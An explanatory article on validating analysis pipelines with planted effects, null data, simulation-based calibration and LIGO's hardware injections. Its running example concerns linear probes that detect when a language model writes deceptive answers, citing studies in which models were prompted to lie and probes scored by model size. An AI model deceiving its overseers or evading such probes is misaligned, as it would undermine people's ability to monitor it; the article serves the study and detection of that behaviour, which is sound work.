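# Checking an analysis pipeline with planted effects and known-answer data

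## What a known-answer check is and what it can show

A known-answer check tests an analysis on data for which the experimenter already knows the correct result. The experimenter either puts an effect of known size into the data, to see whether the analysis finds it, or removes every effect, to see whether the analysis reports one anyway. Several fields have long used similar checks. Software testers in the 1970s added bugs to a program at random and used the share that nobody found to gauge how many real bugs remained. The US standards agency NIST runs encryption programs on inputs with known outputs, but warns that a developer's own run of such a test does not replace formal validation. Biologists use positive and negative controls, and *DoAtlas-1* (2026), a paper on clinical AI, applies both terms to data analysis. Its positive controls are well-established relationships that the analysis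 should reproduce, and its negative controls are pairs of exposure and outcome with no theoretical link.

A known-answer check tests the whole pipeline from raw data to reported conclusion, including collection, cleaning, code, statistics, and human or AI judgement. A fault in any of these can change the conclusion without producing an error message.

### An error of one row

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model internally represents that the text it is writing is deceptive. She collects 2,000 of its answers, half honest and half deceptive, and records the activations for each one. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes at an internal layer for a given input. She trains a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from the activations. If the probe can tell honest from deceptive answers that it was not trained on, the activations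 carry information about whether an answer is deceptive.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, built a pipeline of this sort. They had six models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and used another model to check that the arguments followed the instructions. They then recorded the activations at the last position of each text and fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability.

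If a bug makes the script that joins labels to activations read a header line as data, every label lands one row away from its answer. Because the answers are in random order, the label next to an answer now carries no information about it. The probe scores about 50%, the program finishes normally, and the researcher concludes that the model does not represent deception.

A reader of the literature would not find that number odd. Boxo and colleagues reported chance accuracy for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for models above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. Their success on the larger models is some evidence that the code worked, since the same steps ran on all six models, but it does not establish why the small models scored so low. Only 66.5% of the responses from one 1.5-billion-parameter model counted as deceptive, against 79.2% for a 14-billion-parameter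 model, so part of the gap may come from small models not following the prompt.

One-row errors do happen, including in research that affects patients' treatment. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, re-examined a series of papers that used gene activity to predict which cancer drug would help a patient. Clinical trials were already using these gene signatures to assign patients to treatments. For the drug cisplatin, Baggerly and Coombes plotted the published genes across 30 cell lines and saw no clear split between the sensitive and resistant lines. When they moved one row down the data table and plotted the neighbouring genes, the split appeared. Allowing for this shift, they got 41 of the 45 listed genes by running the original software on the cell lines they had inferred. According to a podcast from the journal Clinical Chemistry, the shift came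 from a header line that nobody had accounted for.

A planted effect would have exposed the researcher's bug in an afternoon. This is a signal of known size and location that the experimenter puts into data or a model to see whether the pipeline finds it. She picks a fixed vector *v* of length 1 and gives each example a fresh label *y*, equal to 1 for a random half of the examples and 0 for the rest. She then replaces each activation *h* with

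*h* + α · *y* · *v*

where α sets the strength of the plant. The new labels go into the file where the honest and deceptive labels stood, and the rest of the pipeline runs unchanged. If the original activations vary along *v* in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a simple cut-off along *v* sorts a share Φ(α/2σ) of the examples correctly, Φ being the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 4σ that comes to 97.7%, and a trained probe should do about as well. With the labels one row out, the probe stays at 50%. The researcher can no longer put the result down to the model, because she placed the signal there herself.

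The plant has to enter upstream of the fault. If she attaches the new labels directly to the activations in memory, they never pass through the script that shifts them, and the check will pass despite the bug. The order of the rows also matters, because if planted and unplanted examples alternate, a shift of one row reverses every label. A probe trained and tested on those labels will score close to 100% while classifying every planted example as unplanted. Accuracy alone would not reveal this, but she also knows the location of the plant, so she can check whether the probe's weights point away from *v* instead of towards it. Baggerly and Coombes also found reversals of this kind. The labels "sensitive" and "resistant" had been swapped for two drugs, so an accurate predictor would have steered patients towards a drug that would not help them.

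### Why a pipeline needs plants and nulls

A pipeline's recovery rate is the share of planted effects that it finds. A high rate is easy to get, since a pipeline that always reports an effect will find every planted one.

A realistic program can behave like that too. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on 1,200 examples at a time, and each activation in the largest model was a list of 5,376 numbers. When each example has more numbers than there are examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any set of labels, even random ones. Kumar scored the probes on separate test examples, but a bug that scored them on their own training examples could produce near-perfect accuracy for a planted vector, for real deception, and for random labels.

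A researcher can catch this fault with null data, from which the effect of interest has been removed so that any finding is false. The false positive rate is the share of null cases in which the pipeline still reports an effect. Here the researcher can make null data by shuffling the labels; in other designs, the null is a network with its weights reset to random values. On shuffled labels, a sound pipeline scores about 50%, while one that tests on its own training data scores near 100%. But a null check can't show whether a pipeline misses real effects. The pipeline with the one-row shift also scores 50% on shuffled labels, and a program that never reports anything would have a false positive rate of zero.

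*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a requirement used in physics that accepted many summaries it should have rejected. Physicists often look for a few variables that summarise a complicated system, and they commonly require that the variables' current values predict their future values. A summary that maps every state to zero meets this requirement perfectly, because zero is always followed by zero. It passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems and failed on the other five only for a numerical reason. In 24 constructed systems with a known correct summary, the requirement accepted 47 of 72 null candidates. With a second requirement, that the summary preserve quantities chosen in advance, the combined test accepted none of the 72 null candidates and still accepted all 24 correct summaries.

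The figure of 24 out of 24 holds when the experimenters give the test the correct summary. When the system's own search step had to estimate the summary first, acceptance fell to 17 out of 24. The point where a plant enters therefore affects which steps the recovery rate covers, and only the lower rate covers the search as well as the test.

Recovery also depends on the size of the planted effect, which a single rate does not show. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), a comparison of language models with recordings of brain activity, uses one strong artificial signal to verify that the code works at all and a graded series of signals to estimate the probability of detection at each strength. Plotting the recovery rate against effect size gives a detection curve. In the probe example, recovering a 4σ plant rules out a shifted column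 but reveals little about a natural signal of 0.3σ, for which even the ideal cut-off along *v* would sort only 56% of examples correctly. According to the brain study, the strength at which detection reached 80% is specific to the simulation's artificial scale and does not translate into signal-to-noise ratios in real recordings.

### How far a pass or a failure should move the researcher

The value of a check depends on how differently sound and faulty pipelines perform on it. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that her pipeline has a serious fault. Suppose also that a sound pipeline passes the check 95% of the time, and that a faulty one passes 10% of the time. These are illustrative figures and not measurements. Among 1,000 pipelines like hers, the outcomes would be:

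| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Sound | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| All | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 that pass, 20 are faulty, so in this example a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 2.6%. A failure raises it to about 82%, because 180 of the 220 that fail are faulty. In the other 18% of failures, the pipeline is fine and the check went wrong, for instance because the planted effect was too weak or the script that inserted it had a bug.

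The 10%, the share of faults that the check misses, is the weakest of the three inputs because researchers will seldom have good grounds for any particular figure. If faulty pipelines passed 60% of the time, because most of the likely faults lie in steps that the plant never reaches, a pass would only lower the chance of a fault from 20% to about 14%. Passing the same check a second time adds far less than the first pass did, since a bug that lets one strong plant through will generally let the next one through as well. A check aimed at different steps adds more.

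### What twenty successes prove

If a researcher plants 20 effects and the pipeline finds all 20, its true miss rate could still be above zero. When the trials are independent and the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding all 20 is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 13.9%. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a pipeline that misses about one effect in seven.

The same problem arises in medicine when a complication has not yet been seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* describes a shortcut that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. After *n* cases without the event, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. For 20 trials that gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure. Software may report a still higher limit because the usual 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. Since a rate cannot fall below zero, the upper limit in effect carries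 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. For 20 out of 20, that limit is 16.8%.

The same arithmetic applies to published checks. If we treat the candidates as independent, the 24 correct summaries accepted in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* are consistent with a miss rate of up to 11.7%, and the 72 rejected nulls with a false positive rate of up to 4.1%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 successes without a miss, and getting it below 1% takes 299. Computer-generated plants are often easy enough to make that such numbers are feasible, but each plant has to be a separate trial. Planting the same vector in the same activations twenty times is closer to one trial than to twenty.

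An upper bound is also not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that using the bound as the rate, out of caution, can damage later calculations that depend on it. They prefer to start from what the investigator knows, because priors that supposedly express ignorance give different answers when there are no events to count. For example, after 20 successes and no misses, a prior that treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an expected miss rate of 1/22, or 4.5%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for expressing ignorance, gives 2.4%.

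### Errors that the plant shares with the pipeline

Running more trials reduces statistical uncertainty, but it doesn't help detect an error that the known answer and the pipeline share. Such shared errors are the main limit of every known-answer check.

The main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope is an expensive example. Its makers tested the surface repeatedly during manufacture and polished away any deviation the test showed. According to NASA's *HST Failure report*, they had set up the optical test incorrectly, so they polished the mirror into the wrong shape. NASA examined the testing device, which had stayed undisturbed for years, and found a spacing error of 1.3 millimetres. Each round of testing had brought the mirror closer to agreement with this faulty device. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that other signs of the problem came up at least three times in 1982, and that senior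 staff at the manufacturer attributed them to faulty test equipment.

The planted vector in the probe example relies on a similar assumption. By adding one fixed direction to the activations, the researcher assumes that a model would represent deception as one fixed direction at the position where she looks, which is what the probe searches for. If the model spreads the information over many positions in the text, or encodes it in a way that no weighted sum can read, the probe will find all the plants and miss the deception. Her conclusion would then be wrong even though the code was correct and the check passed.

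Labels can carry a shared assumption too. In Kumar's simplest dataset, the label "deceptive" means that the system prompt told the model to lie, but in 29–41% of those examples the model gave the correct answer anyway. Kumar scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random example labelled deceptive above a random honest one. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.998 where the model had lied and 0.999 where it had answered correctly. Kumar reads this as consistent with the probe detecting intent to deceive, but also with it merely recognising which prompt the model received. The labels came from the prompt in both cases, so the near-perfect score could not distinguish between these readings. Seeing this ambiguity required checking whether each answer was actually false, which the labels did not record.

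We can roughly estimate the size of this problem for the researcher whose pipeline has a 20% chance of a fault. Suppose her planted effect shares half of all possible faults with the pipeline. Pipelines with those faults pass as often as sound ones, 95% of the time. A pass then leaves a 12% chance of a fault, compared with 2.6% in the earlier calculation. The problem is worst when the same statistical model generates and analyses the data, as in simulation-based calibration, but no design avoids it entirely.

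The usual remedy is a known answer from another source. Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2017) took this approach in *Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*. They tested programs that designers had submitted to a public competition for a new hash function, a procedure that reduces a message to a short fingerprint. Every submitted implementation of one finalist, BLAKE, contained a bug that had gone unnoticed for seven years, so agreement among those implementations was poor evidence that any of them was right. Mouha and colleagues instead checked properties that any hash function should have, for example that the fingerprint changes when part of the message changes. These tests found bugs in 41 of the 86 implementations.

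## Simulating data from the model and recovering its parameters

An analyst can often use the statistical model itself to generate data with known answers. In Bayesian inference, the prior is a probability distribution that describes which values of an unknown quantity are plausible before any data come in, and the data model describes how that quantity produces data. Bayes' rule combines both with the observed data to give the posterior, the distribution over the unknown quantity once the data are in. Because the prior and the data model together also specify how to generate artificial data, a computer can draw a true value from the prior, simulate data from that value, pass only the data to the analysis, and compare the resulting posterior with the true value.

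Simulation-based calibration repeats the simulation and fitting hundreds or thousands of times and checks whether the posteriors are right as often as they should be. For example, 90% intervals should contain the true value in 90% of the runs.

Analysts need such a check because they can write down the exact posterior only for the simplest models. For the rest, a program approximates it with a list of parameter values, called draws, in which plausible values appear more often than implausible ones. The programmer may have coded the wrong model, or the sampling algorithm may fail on this particular model. In either case, the program will usually still print believable numbers.

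### The procedure

Suppose each thermometer from a factory has a fixed error θ, and these errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 degree. The prior for θ is then N(0, 1), where the second number is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. An inspector puts one thermometer in melting ice, at 0 degrees, and takes a single reading *y*, which equals θ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The posterior for θ is N(*y*/2, 1/2). If the reading is 2 degrees, the inspector's best estimate of θ is 1 degree, because on average half of any deviation comes from the noise.

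To test code that is supposed to compute this posterior, the analyst takes five steps:

1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate data *y* from the data model, using θ*.
3. Run the code on *y* and take *L* draws from the posterior that it computes.
4. Count how many of the *L* draws are smaller than θ*. This count is the rank of the true value, a whole number from 0 to *L*.
5. Repeat the first four steps *N* times and plot a histogram of the *N* ranks.

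*Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter in the user guide for the Bayesian modelling program Stan, gives an example with four posterior draws (*L* = 4). The true value is 1.01 and the draws are 1.07, −0.32, −0.99 and 1.51. Two of the draws are smaller than 1.01, so the rank is 2. A model with several parameters gets a separate histogram of ranks for each parameter.

If the code is correct, every rank from 0 to *L* is equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from random variation. A histogram that is clearly not flat means that something is wrong, though not necessarily in the code under test. The analyst has to program the model twice, once to simulate data and once to fit them, and the bug may be in the simulator. The simulator is usually easier to write, but the Stan guide's program for its passing example mistakenly simulates from a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails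 than the normal distribution the text specifies.

### Why every rank is equally likely

The proof rests on the fact that the same pair of θ* and *y* could have arisen in the opposite order. The rules of probability give

*p*(θ*) · *p*(*y* | θ*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(θ* | *y*)

The left side describes the simulation, which draws a true value θ* first and then data *y*. The right side describes drawing *y* first and then θ* from the posterior for those data. Any given pair of θ* and *y* is equally likely under both processes, so once *y* is fixed, the true value is a draw from the exact posterior.

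If the code is correct, it draws *L* more independent values from that posterior, so θ* and these values are *L* + 1 draws from one distribution. When they are sorted, θ* is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, with probability 1/(*L* + 1) for each.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, get the same result by integration. Let *p* be the share of the posterior that lies below θ*. Because θ* comes from that posterior, *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each of the *L* draws falls below θ* with probability *p*, so for a given *p* the rank has a binomial distribution. Averaging over *p* gives

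P(rank = *r*) = ∫₀¹ C(*L*, *r*) *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^(*L* − *r*) d*p* = 1/(*L* + 1)

where C(*L*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* draws out of *L*. The result holds for any model and for any single number computed from its parameters, provided no draw ties with the true value. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, extended it to ties by choosing a random position among the tied values, so the check also works for parameters that can only be whole numbers.

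Correct posteriors average out to the prior across all the simulated datasets. Several papers describe the method as a check of this property, but Modrák and colleagues show that checking it is a different test. In the thermometer example, readings have variance 2, so *y*/√2 has exactly the N(0, 1) distribution of the prior. Code that returned *y*/√2 for every draw would pass the averaging test. The ranks would reveal the error within a few runs, because the true value would always lie below all *L* draws or above all of them.

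### A variance in place of a standard deviation

The posterior in the thermometer example has variance 0.5, so its standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.707. Many functions that generate normal random numbers, including Stan's, take the standard deviation as an argument. If the programmer passes the variance, 0.5, instead, the draws come from a distribution that is centred correctly but too narrow.

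The code's 90% intervals then extend 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82 degrees on either side of *y*/2. The true value varies around *y*/2 with a standard deviation of 0.707, so these intervals contain it only 75.5% of the time. The 50% intervals contain it 37% of the time. No single run would look suspicious, since the estimate is right and the interval has a plausible width.

This slip is easy to make. Talts and colleagues make it in a short example with the same prior and noise, where they give the posterior a standard deviation of 0.5.

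The table compares this bug with two others. The figures come from the normal distribution and assume that *L* is large.

| What the code does | 90% intervals cover | Ranks in lowest tenth | Ranks in middle two tenths | Ranks in highest tenth | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Uses 0.5 as the standard deviation | 75.5% | 18.2% | 14.2% | 18.2% | U-shaped |
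| Uses 1 as the standard deviation | 98.0% | 3.5% | 28.0% | 3.5% | Humped |
| Adds 0.3 degrees to every draw | 87.0% | 19.6% | 18.3% | 4.4% | Falls from left to right |

If the posterior is too narrow, the true value falls above or below most of the draws too often, which produces extreme ranks and a U shape. If it is too wide, the true value falls near the middle of the draws too often, which produces a hump. A slope means the draws are shifted in the direction opposite to the pile-up of ranks. When the draws are too high, for example, few of them fall below the true value, so low ranks are common.

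More simulations make a histogram's shape easier to distinguish from chance variation. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per bar and draw a grey band that each bar of a flat histogram should stay within 99% of the time. With ten bars and 200 simulations, the variance bug puts about 36 ranks in each outer bar, where correct code would rarely put more than 32. With only 20 simulations, the bug puts about seven ranks in the two outer bars combined, instead of the expected four. Correct code would put seven or more there about 9% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence of a bug.

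### Draws that are not independent

The proof assumes independent draws, but the most common sampling algorithms do not produce them. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through the parameter values in steps, each starting from the last, so neighbouring draws resemble each other. As a result, they fall mostly on one side of the true value more often than independent draws would. In the extreme case of *L* identical draws, the rank can only be 0 or *L*. Correct code can therefore produce spikes at the ends of the histogram that look much like the U shape of a posterior that is too narrow.

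Talts and colleagues deal with this by thinning, which means keeping only every *k*-th draw. To choose *k*, they estimate the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would carry the same information:

effective size = number of draws / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring draws, ρ₂ the correlation between draws two steps apart, and so on. If ρ₁ is 0.9 and each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.9, the correlations sum to 9 and the divisor is 19. Ten thousand draws are then equivalent to about 526 independent ones, and the analyst keeps every 19th draw. Spikes caused only by correlation should shrink after thinning. According to Talts and colleagues, spikes that persist are strong evidence that the algorithm is not exploring the whole posterior.

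### From quantiles to ranks

*Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* (Cook, Gelman and Rubin, 2006) introduced the method. At the time, many statisticians wrote their own sampling code for each new model and had few ways to test it. Geweke had proposed a related test in 2004, but it required changes to the software being tested, which some programs did not allow.

Cook and colleagues recorded the posterior quantile of each true value, which is the rank divided by *L*. They converted each quantile to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, and summed the squared z-scores over all *N* simulations. For correct code the sum follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average is *N*. In the thermometer example the variance bug doubles this average. If the quantiles are exact, a test at the 5% level would catch the bug about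 73% of the time with 20 simulations, far fewer than the histogram needs.

They tried the test on correct software and on versions with deliberate errors, using 20 simulations each time and 5,000 draws per simulation. The first model described measurements in six groups. In one faulty version, the code used the total number of observations, 133, where it should have used the number in each group. Every quantity they tracked gave an extreme result, and 15 of 16 p-values were below 0.05 after a single simulation. In another version, they put 5 where the formula called for 5², an error much like the thermometer bug. After adjustment for testing several quantities, the smallest p-value was 0.002, for the parameter with the wrong formula.

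The second model described repeated blood measurements in a clinical trial. When Cook and colleagues cubed the time variable instead of squaring it, the smallest adjusted p-value was 7.1 × 10⁻²⁹, again for the parameter directly affected. When they left out the prior correlations between four parameters, the smallest adjusted p-value was 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the error showed most clearly in the products of those parameters. The test detected no errors in the correct version of either model.

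Cook and colleagues also warn against testing with convenient numbers. Code that uses *s*² instead of *s* gives the right result when *s* is 1. The thermometer example has this defect, because its prior and its noise both have a standard deviation of 1. A programmer who confused variance with standard deviation in either place would still see a flat histogram.

The 2006 test could reject correct software. Talts and colleagues applied it to a linear regression in Stan, which is known to be very accurate for that model, and the histogram suggested serious errors. The theory behind the test held only for an unlimited number of draws. With *L* draws, a quantile can take only *L* + 1 values, and correct code produces a quantile of exactly 0 or exactly 1 with probability 2/(*L* + 1), which makes both the z-score and the sum infinite. With 100 draws and 1,000 simulations, this would happen about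 20 times. Cook and colleagues used 5,000 draws and 20 simulations. If the draws are independent, the chance of even one such quantile for a given parameter is then below 1%, which may be why their examples did not reveal the problem.

Correlated draws made the problem worse, as Gelman acknowledged in a correction published in 2017. In a forum thread called *Cook et al spike at 0*, Stan's developers traced false spikes to the same two causes. Some of their runs had an effective sample size of only 26 from 1,000 draws. They also reproduced the spikes without Stan by rounding random numbers to the nearest thousandth.

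Talts and colleagues replaced the quantiles with ranks, whose uniform distribution is exact at any *L*, and added thinning. They then ran the new method on four analyses with known or suspected problems, taking 100 draws per simulation. They used 10,000 simulations in three of the four.

A regression slope simulated from a prior with standard deviation 10 but fitted with a prior of standard deviation 1 gave a U-shaped histogram. The ranks also showed that a fast approximation called automatic differentiation variational inference drastically underestimated the slope of a regression. The third case was a well-known model of a coaching programme's effect in eight schools, with a parameter τ for how much the effect varies between schools. In the usual formulation of this model, the sampler has trouble reaching small values of τ, and the draws of τ came out too large. An equivalent formulation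 that avoids this difficulty gave flat histograms. The Stan guide repeated the test on the usual formulation with 200 simulations. There τ looked fine but the effect in the first school was badly off, so an analyst who checked only τ would have missed the fault.

The fourth case was a map of HIV prevalence in Kenya, which Talts and colleagues fitted with another approximation, integrated nested Laplace approximation. They could run only 1,000 simulations, and every bar of the histogram stayed inside the grey band. A plot of the cumulative share of ranks was more sensitive and showed slightly too many low ranks. They judged the approximation good enough for a country with a prevalence of around 5.4%, but not for one like Australia, where it is 0.1%.

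### Code that ignores the data

Suppose the thermometer code never reads *y* and returns draws from the prior. The true values also come from the prior, so every rank is equally likely, the histogram is flat, and the 90% intervals cover 90% of true values. The check would pass even though the inspector would get the same answer for every thermometer.

Cook and colleagues mentioned this blind spot in 2006, and later papers treated it as a built-in limit of the method. Modrák and colleagues showed that it comes from ranking only the parameters. The true error lies above the middle of the prior for 75% of thermometers with a positive reading, but for only 25% of those with a negative reading. Each group's histogram therefore slopes steeply, but the slopes cancel when the groups are combined, so the flat overall histogram hides the problem.

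The fix is to rank a quantity that depends on both the data and the parameters. Modrák and colleagues recommend the likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated data given a particular parameter value. In the thermometer example, the likelihood is higher the closer θ is to the reading. The true value differs from the reading only by the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1 degree, while a random draw from the prior differs from it with a standard deviation of √3 degrees. The true value therefore has the higher likelihood in about 70% of comparisons, compared with 50% when the draws come from the correct posterior, and its ranks cluster at the high end.

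Modrák and colleagues prove that this approach can in theory find any error, because every wrong posterior fails the check for some data-dependent quantity. The quantity they construct is the ratio of the correct posterior density to the density that the code implements. Computing this ratio requires already having the right answer, but the likelihood is an important part of it, which helps explain why the likelihood works well in the check.

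They tested the idea on a model in which each data point is a pair of numbers with a correlation of 0.8 and the code has to estimate the two means. They used three data points unless the table gives another number.

| Fault | Ranks of the two means | Ranks of the likelihood of all the data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pass, with occasional small false alarms | Pass, with occasional small false alarms |
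| Returns the prior | Pass | Fail after a handful of simulations |
| Ignores one data point of 3 | Pass | Fail after about 20 simulations |
| Ignores one data point of 20 | Pass | Only a small deviation after 1,000 simulations |
| Leaves out the correlation between the means | Pass | Fail quickly, before any other quantity tested |
| Adds a small random bias to each mean | Fail eventually | Fail noticeably sooner |

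Losing one data point of 20 changes the posterior so little that the likelihood of the whole dataset barely shows the loss, but the likelihood of the missing point alone revealed it fairly quickly. An analyst worried about an indexing error, like the one-row shifts that Baggerly and Coombes found, could therefore rank the likelihoods of the first and last data points separately.

The likelihood isn't always the best quantity to check. Modrák and colleagues took a case from Stan's user forum and compared three ways of coding proportions that add up to 1 and appear in increasing order, using four proportions and ten observations. Two were correct, and the third had an exponent that was off by one in the formula for a change of variables. The resulting bias was so small that someone looking informally at the output would probably have missed it. Checking either the smallest proportion or the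 prior density revealed the error within 400 simulations. Checking the likelihood took much longer, because the error was in the prior and the data carried little information.

Modrák and colleagues also built a wrong posterior by hand in which the errors for positive and negative data cancelled. Both means passed, and the likelihood failed only after many simulations, but the absolute value of either mean failed almost at once. They could not think of a realistic bug that behaves this way. Ranking more quantities increases the number of false alarms. In the comments on *Simulation-based calibration checking (SBC) is stronger than you thought!*, a post on Gelman's statistics blog, Modrák replies that a false alarm requires only some extra scrutiny and more simulations, whereas a missed bug can invalidate the analysis.

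The blind spot matters particularly for neural networks that do Bayesian inference. Researchers train such a network on simulated pairs of parameters and data until it can produce posterior draws for a new dataset directly. Radev and colleagues used simulation-based calibration to validate these networks in 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 they proposed a variant of the check designed for such networks. A trained network largely avoids two of the check's usual difficulties, because it can process thousands of simulated datasets with little compute and its draws are normally independent. But a network that has learned nothing from its input may well return the prior, and ranks of the parameters alone would not reveal that.

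### Cost and exactness

The most common complaint is computing time, since the analyst has to fit the model hundreds of times before touching the real data. Cook and colleagues needed about two and a half hours to run 20 simulations of the clinical trial model. The runs are independent, so a cluster can do them in parallel, and none of the examples in Talts and colleagues took more than a few hours that way. In *Simulation-based calibration*, an earlier post on the same blog, Gelman says that one simulated dataset is often enough to expose a serious problem, such as estimates that blow up or get stuck far from the true value. A single dataset can also provide some repetition if the model has many similar groups, because each group has its own true value to recover.

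Gelman's second concern is that the check tests whether the computation is exactly right, although hardly any computation is. With enough simulations, even a harmless approximation will fail. He would rather measure the size of the error, and suggests dividing the difference between the posterior mean and the true value by the posterior standard deviation. Across simulations, this ratio has a standard deviation of 1 for correct thermometer code and 1.41 for the code with the variance bug, so the analyst can see directly that the buggy code's intervals should be 41% wider.

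### Priors that are too wide

Analysts often choose a very wide prior so that it has little influence on the result. Most parameter values drawn from such a prior are unrealistic, and so are the data simulated from them. The check then runs mostly on unrealistic datasets and may miss a fault that affects only realistic ones.

Gelman usually sets the parameters to one plausible value, simulates data, fits the model, and checks whether the estimates are reasonably close to that value. Talts and colleagues object that correct code can appear to fail such a test while faulty code passes. In the thermometer example, suppose the analyst fixes the true error at 0, simulates many readings, and counts how often the 90% interval contains 0. It does so 98% of the time with the correct code and exactly 90% of the time with the code that has the variance bug. At a true error of 2 degrees, the correct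 code's interval contains the true error only 63% of the time. The 90% guarantee holds on average over the prior and not for each value separately, so coverage at one fixed value is a poor guide to whether the code is right.

Simple recovery is still useful for finding large errors, including code that ignores the data, which the parameter ranks do not reveal. If the analyst sets θ to 2 and simulates 100 readings from the same thermometer, correct code returns an estimate close to 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while code that ignores the data returns 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The choice of θ matters because the faulty code would appear to work if θ were set to 0.

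Another option is to keep the prior and discard the unrealistic datasets. Modrák and colleagues prove that correct code gives uniform ranks within any subset of the simulated data, provided the rule for choosing the subset depends only on the data. The analyst can therefore set a limit on, say, how much the outcomes may vary and discard every dataset that exceeds it. The proof does not hold if the analyst discards runs because the true value looks implausible.

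A newer approach starts from the real data. In his post, Gelman suggested drawing true values from the posterior instead of the prior, simulating a new dataset from each, and fitting the model again. He pointed out that even correct code might then give the wrong coverage. For example, if the real thermometer reading is 2.1, correct code that fits only the simulated reading produces 90% intervals that cover about 85% of the true values.

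Säilynoja and colleagues published a version in 2025 that avoids this problem. The second fit uses the real and simulated data together, according to *Simulation-based calibration checking*, a guide from the makers of ArviZ, a Python library for Bayesian analysis. The posterior from the real data then serves as the prior, so the original proof still applies. The guide recommends this version when the prior is vague, and the original when the analyst wants to know whether the code works across a broad range of datasets. A weakness of the posterior version is that the true values come from the code under test. Code that returned the prior in both fits would still pass the check on parameter ranks, so the likelihood is still worth checking.

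### Whether the model fits the world

None of these versions tests whether the model describes reality. In the Stan guide's failing example, the simulator draws data from a Student-t distribution, but the fitted model uses a normal one. The rank histogram looks flat for the mean but not for the spread, so the check detects the mismatch. If the simulator and the fitted model both use normal noise but real thermometers occasionally give wild readings, the histograms will be flat and the check will miss the problem.

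Talts and colleagues therefore pair the method with posterior predictive checks. The analyst fits the model to the real data, simulates new datasets from the fitted model, and looks for differences between the simulated and real data. For the thermometers, the analyst could take 100 readings from one instrument and compare the most extreme reading with the most extreme in each simulated dataset. A reading 8 degrees from the rest would stand out, even if the code had passed every calibration check.

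## Adding a known effect to real data

Simulated data contain only the kinds of noise that someone programmed into them. A researcher can avoid this limit by adding an effect of known size to real data. The pipeline then has to detect the effect among the noise bursts, correlated variables and recording errors that simulators usually leave out.

The drawback is that real data may already contain effects of the kind under study, in unknown number and size. Physicists looking for rare, brief signals can mostly ignore this, because a random minute of data almost never contains one. Researchers who study patients or language models have to replace or remove the real effect before they plant their own.

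### Moving LIGO's mirrors

LIGO detects gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. Its two observatories are in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Each has two arms with mirrors, and a passing wave changes the difference between the arms' lengths.

*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how LIGO's operators fake a gravitational wave. They shine an extra laser on the mirror at the end of one arm and vary the laser's power, so that the pressure of the light moves the mirror. Moving one mirror is enough because a control system keeps the average arm length steady by changing the other arm's length in the opposite direction. The fake signal then goes through the same control loops, electronics, calibration and search programs as a real one. A sensor monitors the extra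 laser's light reflected from the mirror, so the operators can measure what they injected instead of relying on what they requested.

LIGO calls these planted signals hardware injections. They imitate a real wave imperfectly because they exert a force on the mirrors and a real wave does not, but physicists understand this difference well and it matters only at high frequencies. The laser is also too weak to reproduce the highest frequencies of a neutron-star merger about 330 million light-years away. The teams analysing the data knew about these injections, but not about the one LIGO made secretly in 2010.

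During its first observing run with the upgraded detectors, LIGO confirmed two mergers of black holes. After each detection, the operators injected ten signals that resembled it. The main search found 19 of the 20, and 17 of those were so clear that noise would produce one as strong less than once in 100 years. The search missed the remaining signal because the signal-to-noise ratio at Livingston, which should have been about 6, fell below the cutoff of 5.5. Ordinary noise can easily cause a drop that large.

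Another injection came out much weaker than expected, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 16.1 instead of 22.1 at Hanford and 10.9 instead of 13.4 at Livingston. Biwer and colleagues attribute the loss to a loud burst of noise at Livingston shortly after the injection. Simulated data with only smooth background noise would not have tested the search against such a burst.

The operators also planted other kinds of signals, including a ten-minute random hum similar to the combined signal of many mergers too faint to pick out individually. Physicists express the strength of such a signal as a fraction of the energy density needed to close the universe. The operators injected a value of 8.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the analysis recovered 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, with an uncertainty of 0.6 × 10⁻⁵.

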